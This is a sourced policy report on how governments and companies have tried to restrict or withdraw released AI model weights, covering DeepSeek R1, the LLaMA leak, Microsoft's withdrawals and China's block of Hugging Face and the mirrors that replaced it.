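DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell copies, provided they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also released six smaller models, made by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's answers. DeepSeek reported that the versions with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o1-mini. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters and needs a server, but at 4 bits per parameter the 32-billion version takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card. People could run some of these smaller models at home before any regulator had written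 to DeepSeek.

### Three regulators and one app

Italy acted first, when its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025 how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that European data protection law did not apply to it. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025) reports that the authority's staff found the app gone from Apple's and Google's stores but the website still working. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, but existing users could log in as usual.

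The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. The Garante's press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), announced that the authority had blocked DeepSeek, but the order binds only DeepSeek's two companies and requires nothing of internet providers. The companies could face fines and criminal penalties, but they had no representative in the European Union. OpenAI had closed ChatGPT to Italian visitors after a similar order in 2023, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law covered it. The order has no end date, though the Garante reserved the right to decide differently after a full investigation.

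DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. It removed its app from the Korean stores on the evening of February 15, 2025 while it worked with the country's privacy regulator, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it during the pause. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea* names one recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, which also received the text of users' prompts.

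Downloads resumed on April 28, as Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025) reported, a little over ten weeks after they had stopped. DeepSeek had accepted some of the regulator's recommendations and published a privacy policy in Korean, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The pause was short and incomplete as a ban, but it partly succeeded in getting a foreign company to change its privacy terms, which was closer to what the regulator wanted.

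Germany tried to act against the app through the companies that distribute it. On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that Kamp's office did not fine the company because it could not have enforced a penalty in China.

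On June 27 the office instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). It used Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone send a platform such a notice. The platform must review the notice but makes its own decision. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should judge complicated disputes about data transfers, and points out that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another.

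Google had said by August that it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, and Apple had not answered. Both companies eventually refused, and Germans could still install the app nearly a year after R1's release. *Jahresbericht 2025*, the commissioner's annual report, describes the office's plan to complain through the platforms' internal procedures and then perhaps start an out-of-court dispute.

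None of the three regulators fully stopped the hosted service. The US government could give orders to Anthropic in June 2026, but Italy, South Korea and Germany were dealing with a provider in China. They had to rely on DeepSeek or an app store to cooperate. A network block would have been stronger, but it would have required orders to internet providers.

### Bans on government systems

Governments have much more control over their own computers. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, and other countries and several US states adopted similar rules. An employer can delete an app from the phones it manages and block the website on its own network without help from DeepSeek or Apple.

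The broadest US measure came later. In an order dated July 24, 2026, and published on October 20, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the order, which does not cover national security systems. A December 2025 law had already dealt with some of those systems. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception and needed a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical function. If the 60 days ran from the date on the order, they ended on September 22, four weeks before DHS published it.

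Unlike the European measures, this order also applies to the weights. It covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which seems to include a program that runs R1 on a server in Virginia and never contacts DeepSeek. Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) therefore describes deleting the app as only the first step.

Such products are hard to find. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. DHS encourages agencies to monitor their internet traffic until they have removed DeepSeek completely. Monitoring should detect an employee opening DeepSeek's website, but it would not reveal that a supplier's customer-service program runs on one of the six smaller models. The agency would have to ask the supplier, which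 might not know either if it had bought the component from someone else. The order also does not cover private use, so officials can still use DeepSeek at home.

### The weights over the same months

Microsoft began offering R1 on its Azure cloud service on January 29, 2025, the same day DeepSeek told the Garante it had withdrawn its Italian app. Amazon followed a day later. Both companies ran the weights on their own computers, which the MIT licence allowed them to do without DeepSeek's permission.

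Derivatives appeared just as quickly. In late January, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face counted more than 500 models on the hub that developers had made from R1. Together they had been downloaded 2.5 million times, about five times as often as the original weights. Download counts don't measure how many people used the models, but within about ten days, much of the activity around R1 had moved to files that DeepSeek had not published and could not withdraw.

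Some developers wanted to change R1's answers. Users had noticed that DeepSeek's app would begin to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and then delete the answer. A filter on DeepSeek's service deleted these answers, so this didn't happen when someone else ran the model. But DeepSeek had also trained R1 to refuse such questions or repeat the Chinese government's position, and that behaviour is in the weights.

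In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek's R1 meant to remove the original's censorship. Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that China censors, collected some 40,000 prompts about them and trained R1 further on factual answers. It reported that the new model answered these questions and that its reasoning was about as good as the original's. Perplexity also released the weights, so other companies could host the modified version.

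Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, but it continued to sell access to R1 through Azure. Its president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the company barred the app because of concerns about data going to China and about propaganda. Smith said that Microsoft had been able to examine and change the model to remove harmful effects, which it could not have done with the app.

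### A bill against importing Chinese AI

On January 29, 2025, nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that might have applied to the weights themselves. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would have prohibited "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. TechInformed (2025) interpreted this as a ban on downloading R1, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for individuals.

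The bill's definitions cover any technology or intellectual property, including copyrighted works, that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Read literally, the ban could apply to a Chinese research paper on machine learning. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill could stifle American research and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect.

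It is less clear how the ban would have applied to downloaded weights. The bill borrows existing legal definitions of "export" and "reexport", but its general definitions do not include "importation". Downloading weights from a server in China looks like an import, but downloading them from an American server after someone else has brought in the first copy may not be. A court would also have had to decide whether R1 1776, which an American company made from Chinese weights, was "developed or produced" in China. DeepSeek's smaller models raise a similar problem because some of them were made from Meta's models.

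The import ban would have started 180 days after the bill became law. Even if it had become law on the day Hawley introduced it, Americans would have had six months to download R1 and make derivatives before the ban took effect in late July 2025. The import clause did not forbid them to keep or use their copies afterwards.

Congress did not take up the bill. wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. New proposals in 2026 addressed Chinese open-weight models.

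### What the restrictions were for

Whether R1's spread counts as a failure depends on which harm a government wanted to prevent.

| Concern | Effect of blocking DeepSeek's service | Effect of running the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts and personal data go to China | Less data goes there, if users comply | The data goes to the new host instead |
| The model learned personal data in training | None on existing copies | The data stays in every copy |
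| The model refuses or slants political answers | Fewer people see them in the app | The app's filter goes; the training remains unless someone changes it |
| The model can help with something dangerous | None on existing copies | The ability remains, and users can remove safeguards |
| DeepSeek earns money from users | It loses customers | It earns nothing from a free download |

The Italian, South Korean and German authorities were mainly concerned with the first of these. A weight file cannot send anything to China by itself, so a German company that runs R1 on its own server in Frankfurt avoids the transfer that Kamp objected to. That company still has to follow data protection law, and the regulator can visit it and enforce a fine. Downloads of R1 therefore didn't undermine these authorities' aim, and each user who switched from the app to a European host advanced it slightly, although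 nobody seems to have measured how many did.

Personal data in the weights is a separate privacy problem. Discussing language models in general, Kamp's office explains in its annual report that once a model has learned personal data in training, the only ways to erase that data may be to delete the whole model, including every published copy, or to retrain it using machine unlearning. The office concludes that people's objections have to take effect before training begins, since an authority that cannot recall the copies cannot fully repair the harm later.

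Publishing the weights made some of R1's political restrictions easier to fix. People who used the app had to accept DeepSeek's filter and training, while Perplexity could retrain the model and give away the result. This helps only users who choose the retrained version. Someone who downloads the original for a school or newsroom still gets the effects of DeepSeek's training, and may not notice them when the model gives a slanted answer instead of refusing.

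If the concern is what people can do with a model, such as write malicious software, blocking the app has almost no effect on anyone who can run the weights or pay another host. It may push them to a version with fewer safeguards, on a machine where nobody logs their prompts.

Much of the DHS order's reasoning is about DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal information, stores it in China and may expose government secrets in employees' prompts. These concerns don't justify removing a product that runs R1 on American servers. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or security vulnerabilities, and this concern does apply to such a product. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, lists potential malware among the order's main grounds. How much the wider ban protects agencies therefore depends on whether R1's weights are unsafe.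 An agency could test a particular file and the software that runs it, though no test can rule out every hidden behaviour.

Hawley's stated reasons for the import bill apply more to DeepSeek's hosted service than to its weights. In his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he said that "every dollar and gig of data that flows into Chinese AI" would ultimately be used against the United States. DeepSeek receives money and data from someone who pays for its API, but neither from someone who downloads R1 from Hugging Face and runs it in Ohio. It may still gain reputation and influence when developers abroad build on its models.

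DeepSeek's app and the R1 weights have also differed since 2025, because the company replaced R1 in the app with newer models. A restriction on the app applies to whichever model the app is running at the time. The R1 files that people downloaded in January 2025 have not changed, and neither has their licence.

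## The LLaMA leak and other attempts to withdraw released weights

DeepSeek wanted people to copy R1, but Meta meant to share the weights of its LLaMA models only with researchers it had approved. The weights leaked in March 2023, and Meta then tried to get some of the copies taken down.

### From the release to the takedown notices

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) called this a public release, but the licence covered only noncommercial research, and Meta granted access to applicants case by case. *LLaMA* (2023), the accompanying paper, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks despite being less than a tenth as large, and that it could run on a single graphics chip.

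About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to Friday, March 3, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* puts it on the Thursday. For The Verge, the engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

The link soon appeared on Meta's own GitHub page. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by opening a pull request, which visitors can read even if the owner never accepts it. In one pull request, a user proposed adding the torrent link beside Meta's application form to "save bandwidth". Another included a torrent with a different set of weights. A commenter on Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* pointed out that a pull request with the link had been there for days.

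Meta did not deny the leak. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a spokesperson told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that Meta still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

The programmer Shawn Presser, known on GitHub as shawwn, then found a faster way to get the files. The leaker had included a personal download link from Meta in the torrent, apparently by accident, and it still worked. Presser published llama-dl, a repository with a script that used this link to download all four models. The script downloaded 235 gigabytes in 98 minutes, whereas the torrent would have taken about six hours. When Presser opened the files in a torrent program, it began sharing them immediately, which meant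 every piece matched the torrent's hashes.

Meta shut off the link a couple of hours after Presser published the script. This worked immediately because Meta controlled the link. But Presser already had the files, so he uploaded them to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and changed the script to download them from there.

### What the notices removed

Other people uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The best-documented request is a DMCA notice dated March 20, in which OpSec Online, acting for Meta, asked GitHub to remove the llama-dl repository (Meta, 2023). OpSec had looked at some of the repository's forks and believed that all or most of the forks infringed Meta's copyright to the same extent as the original.

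GitHub normally requires a rights holder to investigate and name each fork, a rule it announced in *A Better DMCA Process*. It makes an exception when a fork network contains more than 100 repositories and the sender alleges that most of them infringe. GitHub therefore applied Meta's notice, which named one repository, to all 403 in the network.

The takedown removed 403 copies of llama-dl, which contained a script and instructions. This made the weights harder to find but deleted none of them, because they were stored on Cloudflare's R2 service. Meta would have needed to send Cloudflare a separate notice to remove that copy, and it had no company to contact about the torrent. By March 20, people had also had 17 days to download the files.

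llama-dl later came back on GitHub. Presser's page does not explain why, but GitHub's procedure allows for it. Someone who thinks a notice is mistaken can send a counter-notice, after which there is a GitHub waiting period of 10 to 14 days. Under the DMCA, the host can then restore the material unless the rights holder has gone to court.

The takedowns on Hugging Face were incomplete too. Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a copy converted for a popular software library, was still on the site in November 2024. Its page also gave a magnet link to a torrent of all four sizes in the converted format. That torrent has a different info-hash from the original leak's. The copy's survival is weak evidence of how hard Meta was trying by then, because Meta had since released several newer models and had less reason to pursue copies of an old one.

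### Whether anyone owns the weights

Meta's notice claimed copyright in LLaMA, but it is uncertain whether weights can be copyrighted. US copyright law protects original expression by human authors. Meta's researchers wrote the training code, designed the network and selected the data, but no person chose the value of any weight. An algorithm set all 65 billion by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors in predicting text. On this view, the weights are closer to the output of a calculation than to a human author's expression.

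One argument for copyright in the weights is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that a machine produced from human work. Another is that the selection of the training data may have been creative. But a compiler translates the programmer's own code, while LLaMA was trained mostly on text by other people, including Wikipedia and books from Project Gutenberg. If the weights counted as a kind of translation of that text, some of the rights might belong to its writers.

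European law also has a database right, which rewards investment and does not require creativity. But it covers collections of independent items that people can look up individually, and a single weight means nothing without the others. Trade secret law might help a company pursue the person who leaked a file, but it is much less useful against strangers who download the file after it has spread online.

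Meta did not have to prove that it held copyright in the weights to get llama-dl removed. A DMCA notice requires a good-faith claim, and hosts usually comply because ignoring a valid notice can make them liable. If the uploader had contested the notice, Meta would have had to let the file return or ask a court to rule on its copyright. A loss could have weakened its claim to every later model. With llama-dl, the court would also have had to decide whether linking to the weights was unlawful.

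A developer can also rely on a contract. Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* refers to Meta's ownership of the Llama materials and sets conditions on their use. A company that accepts those conditions may be bound by them even if copyright doesn't protect the weights, but someone who gets the same file from a torrent may never have agreed to them.

### Running LLaMA at home

At first the leaked files were of little use to most people. The Verge described LLaMA as a "raw" system that took technical skill to set up and that Meta had not trained for conversation. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, expected computing power to be the biggest constraint, since most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest version.

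Programmers reduced this constraint within weeks. A user quoted on Presser's page had quantized the 65-billion-parameter model to 8 bits and was running it on one rented graphics chip for $1.50 an hour. Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory. That March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that made it practical to run the models on ordinary processors.

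llama.cpp came without weights, so a notice about LLaMA's files would not have removed it. Its developers also didn't assume that their users had pirated the model. In April, Justine (2023) announced a new way for the program to load weights and told new users to request access from Meta. Some people surely ignored this advice, but the software would have been useful to approved researchers even if nobody had leaked anything.

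The same is true of the first derivatives. Researchers at Stanford trained LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Another academic group, LMSYS, made a chatbot called Vicuna and found a way to publish it without publishing LLaMA. It released only the difference between the two models:

Vicuna's weights = LLaMA's weights + published difference

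The difference is useless by itself. An approved researcher could add it to an official copy of the weights, but anyone with a leaked copy could use that instead.

Some users expected Meta to take action against derivatives. On one model's Hugging Face page, edmundronald asked for a more durable copy in a post titled *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, and another user suggested this was to guard against a notice from Meta. A third replied that a torrent existed "but I can't legally link it here", and directed people to LMSYS's chat server. The threat of a takedown alone had made the file slightly harder to find and given people a reason to back it up.

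### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, given the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, and requested copies of any takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API, which would have kept the weights on Meta's computers.

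The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and stop a few companies from dominating the field. They worried mainly that Meta could not update or withdraw LLaMA once criminals had it. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment but restated Meta's commitment to open science.

Six weeks later, on July 18, Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most companies to use it commercially. People still had to request the weights, and Meta sent them links that expired after 24 hours. Much of the earlier dispute became moot because businesses that wanted a good Meta model no longer had a reason to use a leaked one.

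Little evidence supports the common claim that the leak pushed Meta towards open release. Meta had planned from the start to give LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, and it defended that policy within days of the leak. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to its commercial success. By June, VentureBeat was reporting on plans for a commercial version. Hobbyists' enthusiasm may have encouraged Meta, since they were improving its technology for free, but Meta could have learned much the same from approved researchers' work.

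The leak's most direct effect was to let people without approval use the weights about four and a half months before Llama 2 came out. If Meta would have released Llama 2 anyway, a perfect recall of LLaMA could have delayed these people by roughly that long. It would not have prevented everything that alarmed critics. Software engineer Alfredo Ortega made a LLaMA chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech, but according to *Runaway LLaMA*, he obtained the weights legitimately, so Meta's screening had already failed to prevent that use.

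### Stolen, passed on or withdrawn

An earlier well-known leak occurred in October 2022, when someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a company that sold access to a story writer and a generator of anime-style images. NovelAI announced that the thief had taken proprietary software and source code. The torrent that followed also contained weights, including those of the new image generator. This case seems to contradict the *International AI Safety Report*'s statement that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, though the report may have left it out because NovelAI's announcement did not mention weights.

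Hobbyists blended NovelAI's model with others. The simplest kind of merge takes a weighted average of two models with the same structure:

merged weight = *a* × (weight from model A) + (1 − *a*) × (weight from model B)

With *a* = 0.5, each model contributes equally. The merged file usually has a new name, and people can merge it again. Someone may therefore use part of a stolen model without knowing it, and the original owner would have trouble proving how much of the stolen model the file contains.

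The French company Mistral took a relaxed approach to a leak in January 2024. An anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called miqu to Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model available only as a hosted service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2. He didn't demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

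The leaker had uploaded only quantized versions of miqu. Other users expanded one of these back to 16 bits to train it further, but this could not restore the precision lost in quantization. Mistral's unquantized weights therefore stayed private. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the customer, as Biddle and colleagues had hoped fingerprints would.

On April 15, 2024, Microsoft researchers published their model WizardLM-2, then deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. Android Authority quotes them as saying they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step. Microsoft requires a safety board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

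404 Media reported that several people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again to the same two sites. The hosting company OctoAI had started offering it to customers under another name at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI closed its service later that year after Nvidia bought the company. The copy that alpindale uploaded, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original.

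The company Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take it down and then dropped the request. In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face pages, including the model's original page, without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until their developers changed the address or users supplied a local copy. Volunteers put up a mirror, and the thousands of derivatives that people had made over 22 months were unaffected.

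### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has withdrawn at least two more models since then. On August 25, 2025, it released VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech by as many as four voices, and it published the weights of a larger version the next day. On September 5, Microsoft announced that it had removed the code for generating speech because people had used the model in ways that did not fit its research purpose (*VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft still links to the weights of the smaller version, but it has disabled the online demonstration.

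vibevoice-community (2025) dates the removal to September 4 and began its backup the same day. It links to copies of both the larger and smaller models. Microsoft's withdrawal ended its own work on that part of the project, but outsiders have made the surviving version easier to adapt by adding code for training it on new voices and languages.

Microsoft had built protections into VibeVoice, including a spoken notice that AI had generated the audio and an inaudible watermark. It also logged requests so it could look for patterns of abuse. *vibevoice-models*, a collection of re-uploaded weights, describes all three as part of the weights. This may be true of the notice and the watermark, but Microsoft can log requests only on a service it runs.

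The second withdrawal involved Mage-Flow, a 4-billion-parameter image model that Microsoft released on July 22, 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). The official weights later disappeared from Hugging Face. M-vdBerg's page, also titled *Mage-Flow*, offers a copy downloaded around July 30, so the original was public for at least about eight days. M-vdBerg gives no reason for the removal and promises to delete the mirror if a rights holder asks.

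Some of the six versions of Mage-Flow are harder to find than others. M-vdBerg's mirror contains one, and Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* has four, in full and quantized form, for use with a popular image program. Neither includes the two base versions, which developers might prefer for further training. M-vdBerg also left blank the field for the revision of Microsoft's files that was copied. The mirror lists checksums, but without Microsoft's own list, users can only confirm that a download matches M-vdBerg's copy.

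| Model | Who put the weights online | Time before removal | What disappeared | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | A thief, in 2022 | No effective removal | Nothing that stopped the torrent | The torrent and many merged models |
| LLaMA | Someone with access, in 2023 | 17 days until the GitHub notice | Some uploads; 403 repositories with a download script | The torrent, private copies and converted copies |
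| miqu | A customer's employee, in 2024 | Not removed | Nothing | The upload and its derivatives |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, in 2022 | 22 months | Runway's page | Mirrors and thousands of derivatives |
| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft, in 2024 | Hours | The official pages | Re-uploads |
| VibeVoice (larger version) | Microsoft, in 2025 | About 9 days | The weights and speech code | Re-uploads and an expanded version of the code |
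| Mage-Flow | Microsoft, in 2026 | At least about 8 days | The official weights | A mirror and repackaged copies |

The table lists models that people noticed and wanted to keep, so it can't show how often withdrawal works. It does show that a popular model can spread within a few hours. Some enthusiasts now prepare for removals. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises torrents of open models as impossible to take down, though they still depend on people continuing to share the files.

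### Companies that need permission

Takedowns and licences matter most to people who have something to lose. A bank or hospital that built a product on the leaked LLaMA would have risked a lawsuit from Meta and questions from its customers, whatever a court eventually decided about copyright. Stanford's researchers held back Alpaca's weights even though anyone could torrent LLaMA, the model they had started from. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, quoted by CyberScoop, thought the leak had produced the worst outcome because LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious user who looked for it.

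Companies using the models Microsoft withdrew were in a much better legal position. Microsoft had published VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which DeepSeek also used for R1. That licence has no clause for revoking permission. WizardLM-2's largest version had a similarly permissive licence. A business that already had the files could reasonably keep using them, and hosts had little legal reason to delete re-uploads. Microsoft could withdraw its support and its name, but it would have found it hard to justify a copyright takedown notice against people who followed the licence.

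Meta's licences for its later models still give it some control over known organisations. Tech Jack Solutions lists restrictions that vary by version, such as a threshold of 700 million monthly users. The Llama 4 licence excludes people and companies based in the European Union from the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A German carmaker can still download Llama 4 from a mirror, but its lawyers will probably tell it to choose a different model. In 2026 the Heretic project, which publishes models with their safeguards removed, deleted its Llama derivatives after a legal notice sent on Meta's behalf, according to Techyon's *Meta Legal Notice Spurs Heretic Project's Recantation of Llama Model Derivatives*.

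## China's block of Hugging Face and the mirrors that replaced it

Meta and Microsoft tried to remove individual models, but in 2023 China blocked all of Hugging Face, the largest model hub. The files remained available outside China, and people in China soon had other ways to download them.

### The block and its possible causes

Hugging Face had been trying to win over Chinese developers. L-Squared, an anonymous ChinaTalk contributor, reports in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that the company opened an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat in November 2022 and started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023. It also appointed a head for China, who spoke at a government-sponsored conference in Shanghai that July.

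On May 8, 2023, a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu reported that Hugging Face would not open. Access soon returned, but by September 12 the site was unreachable again, and it stayed that way. A Beijing engineer who posted as Johnson7788 contacted the company, ran network tests and concluded on September 19 that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had blocked the site. His Zhihu answer received 1,000 upvotes before it became unavailable in mid-October.

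Hugging Face confirmed the problem on October 20. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a company spokesperson as saying there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now". The spokesperson did not name the regulations, and the Chinese government gave no public reason.

The most common explanation is China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, four weeks before the lasting block. According to *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2026), AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass security assessments, and the content they generate must uphold socialist values. Hugging Face let visitors try thousands of models that nobody had submitted for assessment. L-Squared and Matsakis both suggest that the rules may have caused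 the block, and a doctoral student on Zhihu had no doubt that the site broke them.

This explanation is an inference from timing and from what the rules say. The first outage came two months before the regulator issued the final rules, although a draft had been public since April. The order in which China blocked parts of Hugging Face also fits the explanation poorly. The demonstrations that let visitors use a model without downloading it run on a separate domain, hf.space. They resemble a public AI service far more than a list of files does, so a regulator enforcing the new rules might have blocked them first. But in *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, users report that the demonstrations stopped working long after the main site did. The thread is weak evidence because it includes no measurements.

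L-Squared suggests that China also blocked Hugging Face to push developers towards Chinese platforms. The 2023 rules encourage Chinese innovation in basic AI technology and public platforms for training data, and in 2020 the government hired the code-hosting site Gitee to build a Chinese open-source repository. These measures show that officials wanted domestic alternatives, but not that they blocked Hugging Face to get them.

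Encryption may also help explain why China blocked the whole site. It hides which model a user is requesting, so a censor who objects to ten models must either persuade the company to remove them or block the several hundred thousand others too.

Hugging Face removed some models that the Chinese government would probably have disliked. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes voice models that imitated China's president singing. One was named "WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4", after a nickname that Xi's critics use. A Hugging Face co-founder removed one of the models, explaining that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the software used to make it, and that Hugging Face's own rules forbid impersonation without consent. Similar models of President Joe Biden stayed online.

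404 Media published its findings a few weeks after the company confirmed the block, and questioned whether Hugging Face was enforcing its rules selectively. Hugging Face had a commercial reason to avoid offending Beijing, but there is no public evidence that Chinese officials asked for the removals. Hubs often moderate inconsistently because they act on models that people report. Hugging Face did not regain access to China after the removals.

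### Why GitHub came back

China has treated GitHub more leniently than Hugging Face. It blocked GitHub in January 2013 but restored access within days, after programmers protested and the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee publicly criticised the block. L-Squared writes that the site's importance to Chinese programmers prevented a permanent ban, and Matsakis similarly writes that many developers could not do their jobs without it. GitHub became unreachable again in October 2023 but was back by October 18, while Hugging Face had already been blocked before the outage.

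Hugging Face mattered to fewer people than GitHub, which programmers in almost every industry use. In 2023 relatively few programmers needed to download model weights. Officials could also point to a domestic substitute, Alibaba's ModelScope, which had been open for ten months. The most influential companies and universities had less reason to complain than others, because they could often use VPNs legally. Johnson7788, who had no such influence, asked a government chatbot which department was responsible, and it replied that the question was too profound. He also telephoned and emailed several government bodies, and each sent him to another.

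### How HF-Mirror relays the files

HF-Mirror is the best-known replacement. It describes itself as a public-interest project that helps developers in China download models and datasets quickly and reliably. Its maintainer, who uses the name padeoe, accepts donations and also advertises a commercial cloud service on the site. He was apparently accepting donations by the end of October 2023, since the donation code's file name includes the date October 31.

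Most people download from Hugging Face with the company's own command-line tool. The tool normally requests files from Hugging Face's domain, but users can send every request to the mirror instead by entering its domain in a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. The rest of each file's address stays the same, so a program written for Hugging Face usually works without other changes. Users can also search the mirror in a browser or download files with the mirror's own program, which is designed to handle dropped connections.

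HF-Mirror passes a user's request on to Hugging Face and returns the file. The network filter detects a connection to HF-Mirror, not to Hugging Face, so users don't need a VPN and avoid its cost and legal risk.

Gated models, such as Meta's Llama 2, take more effort to download because they require an account and an approved request. HF-Mirror does not support logins, which it says is to protect users' accounts. Users have to log in to the real Hugging Face, get permission, create an access token and add it to the download command. Someone in China therefore needs a VPN or a friend abroad at least once. The download tool then sends the token to the mirror, whose operator could in principle read and use it. Many people probably avoid this by looking for an ungated copy that somebody has uploaded.

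HF-Mirror seems to forward requests to Hugging Face rather than serve as an independent archive. *huggingface-hub的几个bug的解决方案记录*, padeoe's notes on bugs in the download tool, explains how to upload files to a Hugging Face account through the mirror, which only makes sense if the mirror passes them on to the original site.

HF-Mirror gives people in China another route to the files on Hugging Face, much as a VPN does. It may keep temporary copies of popular files, but if Hugging Face deletes a model, the mirror will probably lose it too.

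The mirror also depends on Hugging Face's software. padeoe writes that the company stopped promoting the HF_ENDPOINT setting after it ended an experiment with private hubs. The company said the setting would keep working, but he worried that new programmers might not know about it and break it by accident. Some versions of the tools ignored the setting during uploads, and others failed to load certain datasets. Users had to install older versions until Hugging Face fixed the bugs.

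### ModelScope and other domestic hubs

ModelScope stores models itself. Its *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (2026) describes the platform as open, neutral and non-profit. Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started ModelScope in November 2022, ten months before the lasting block of Hugging Face began.

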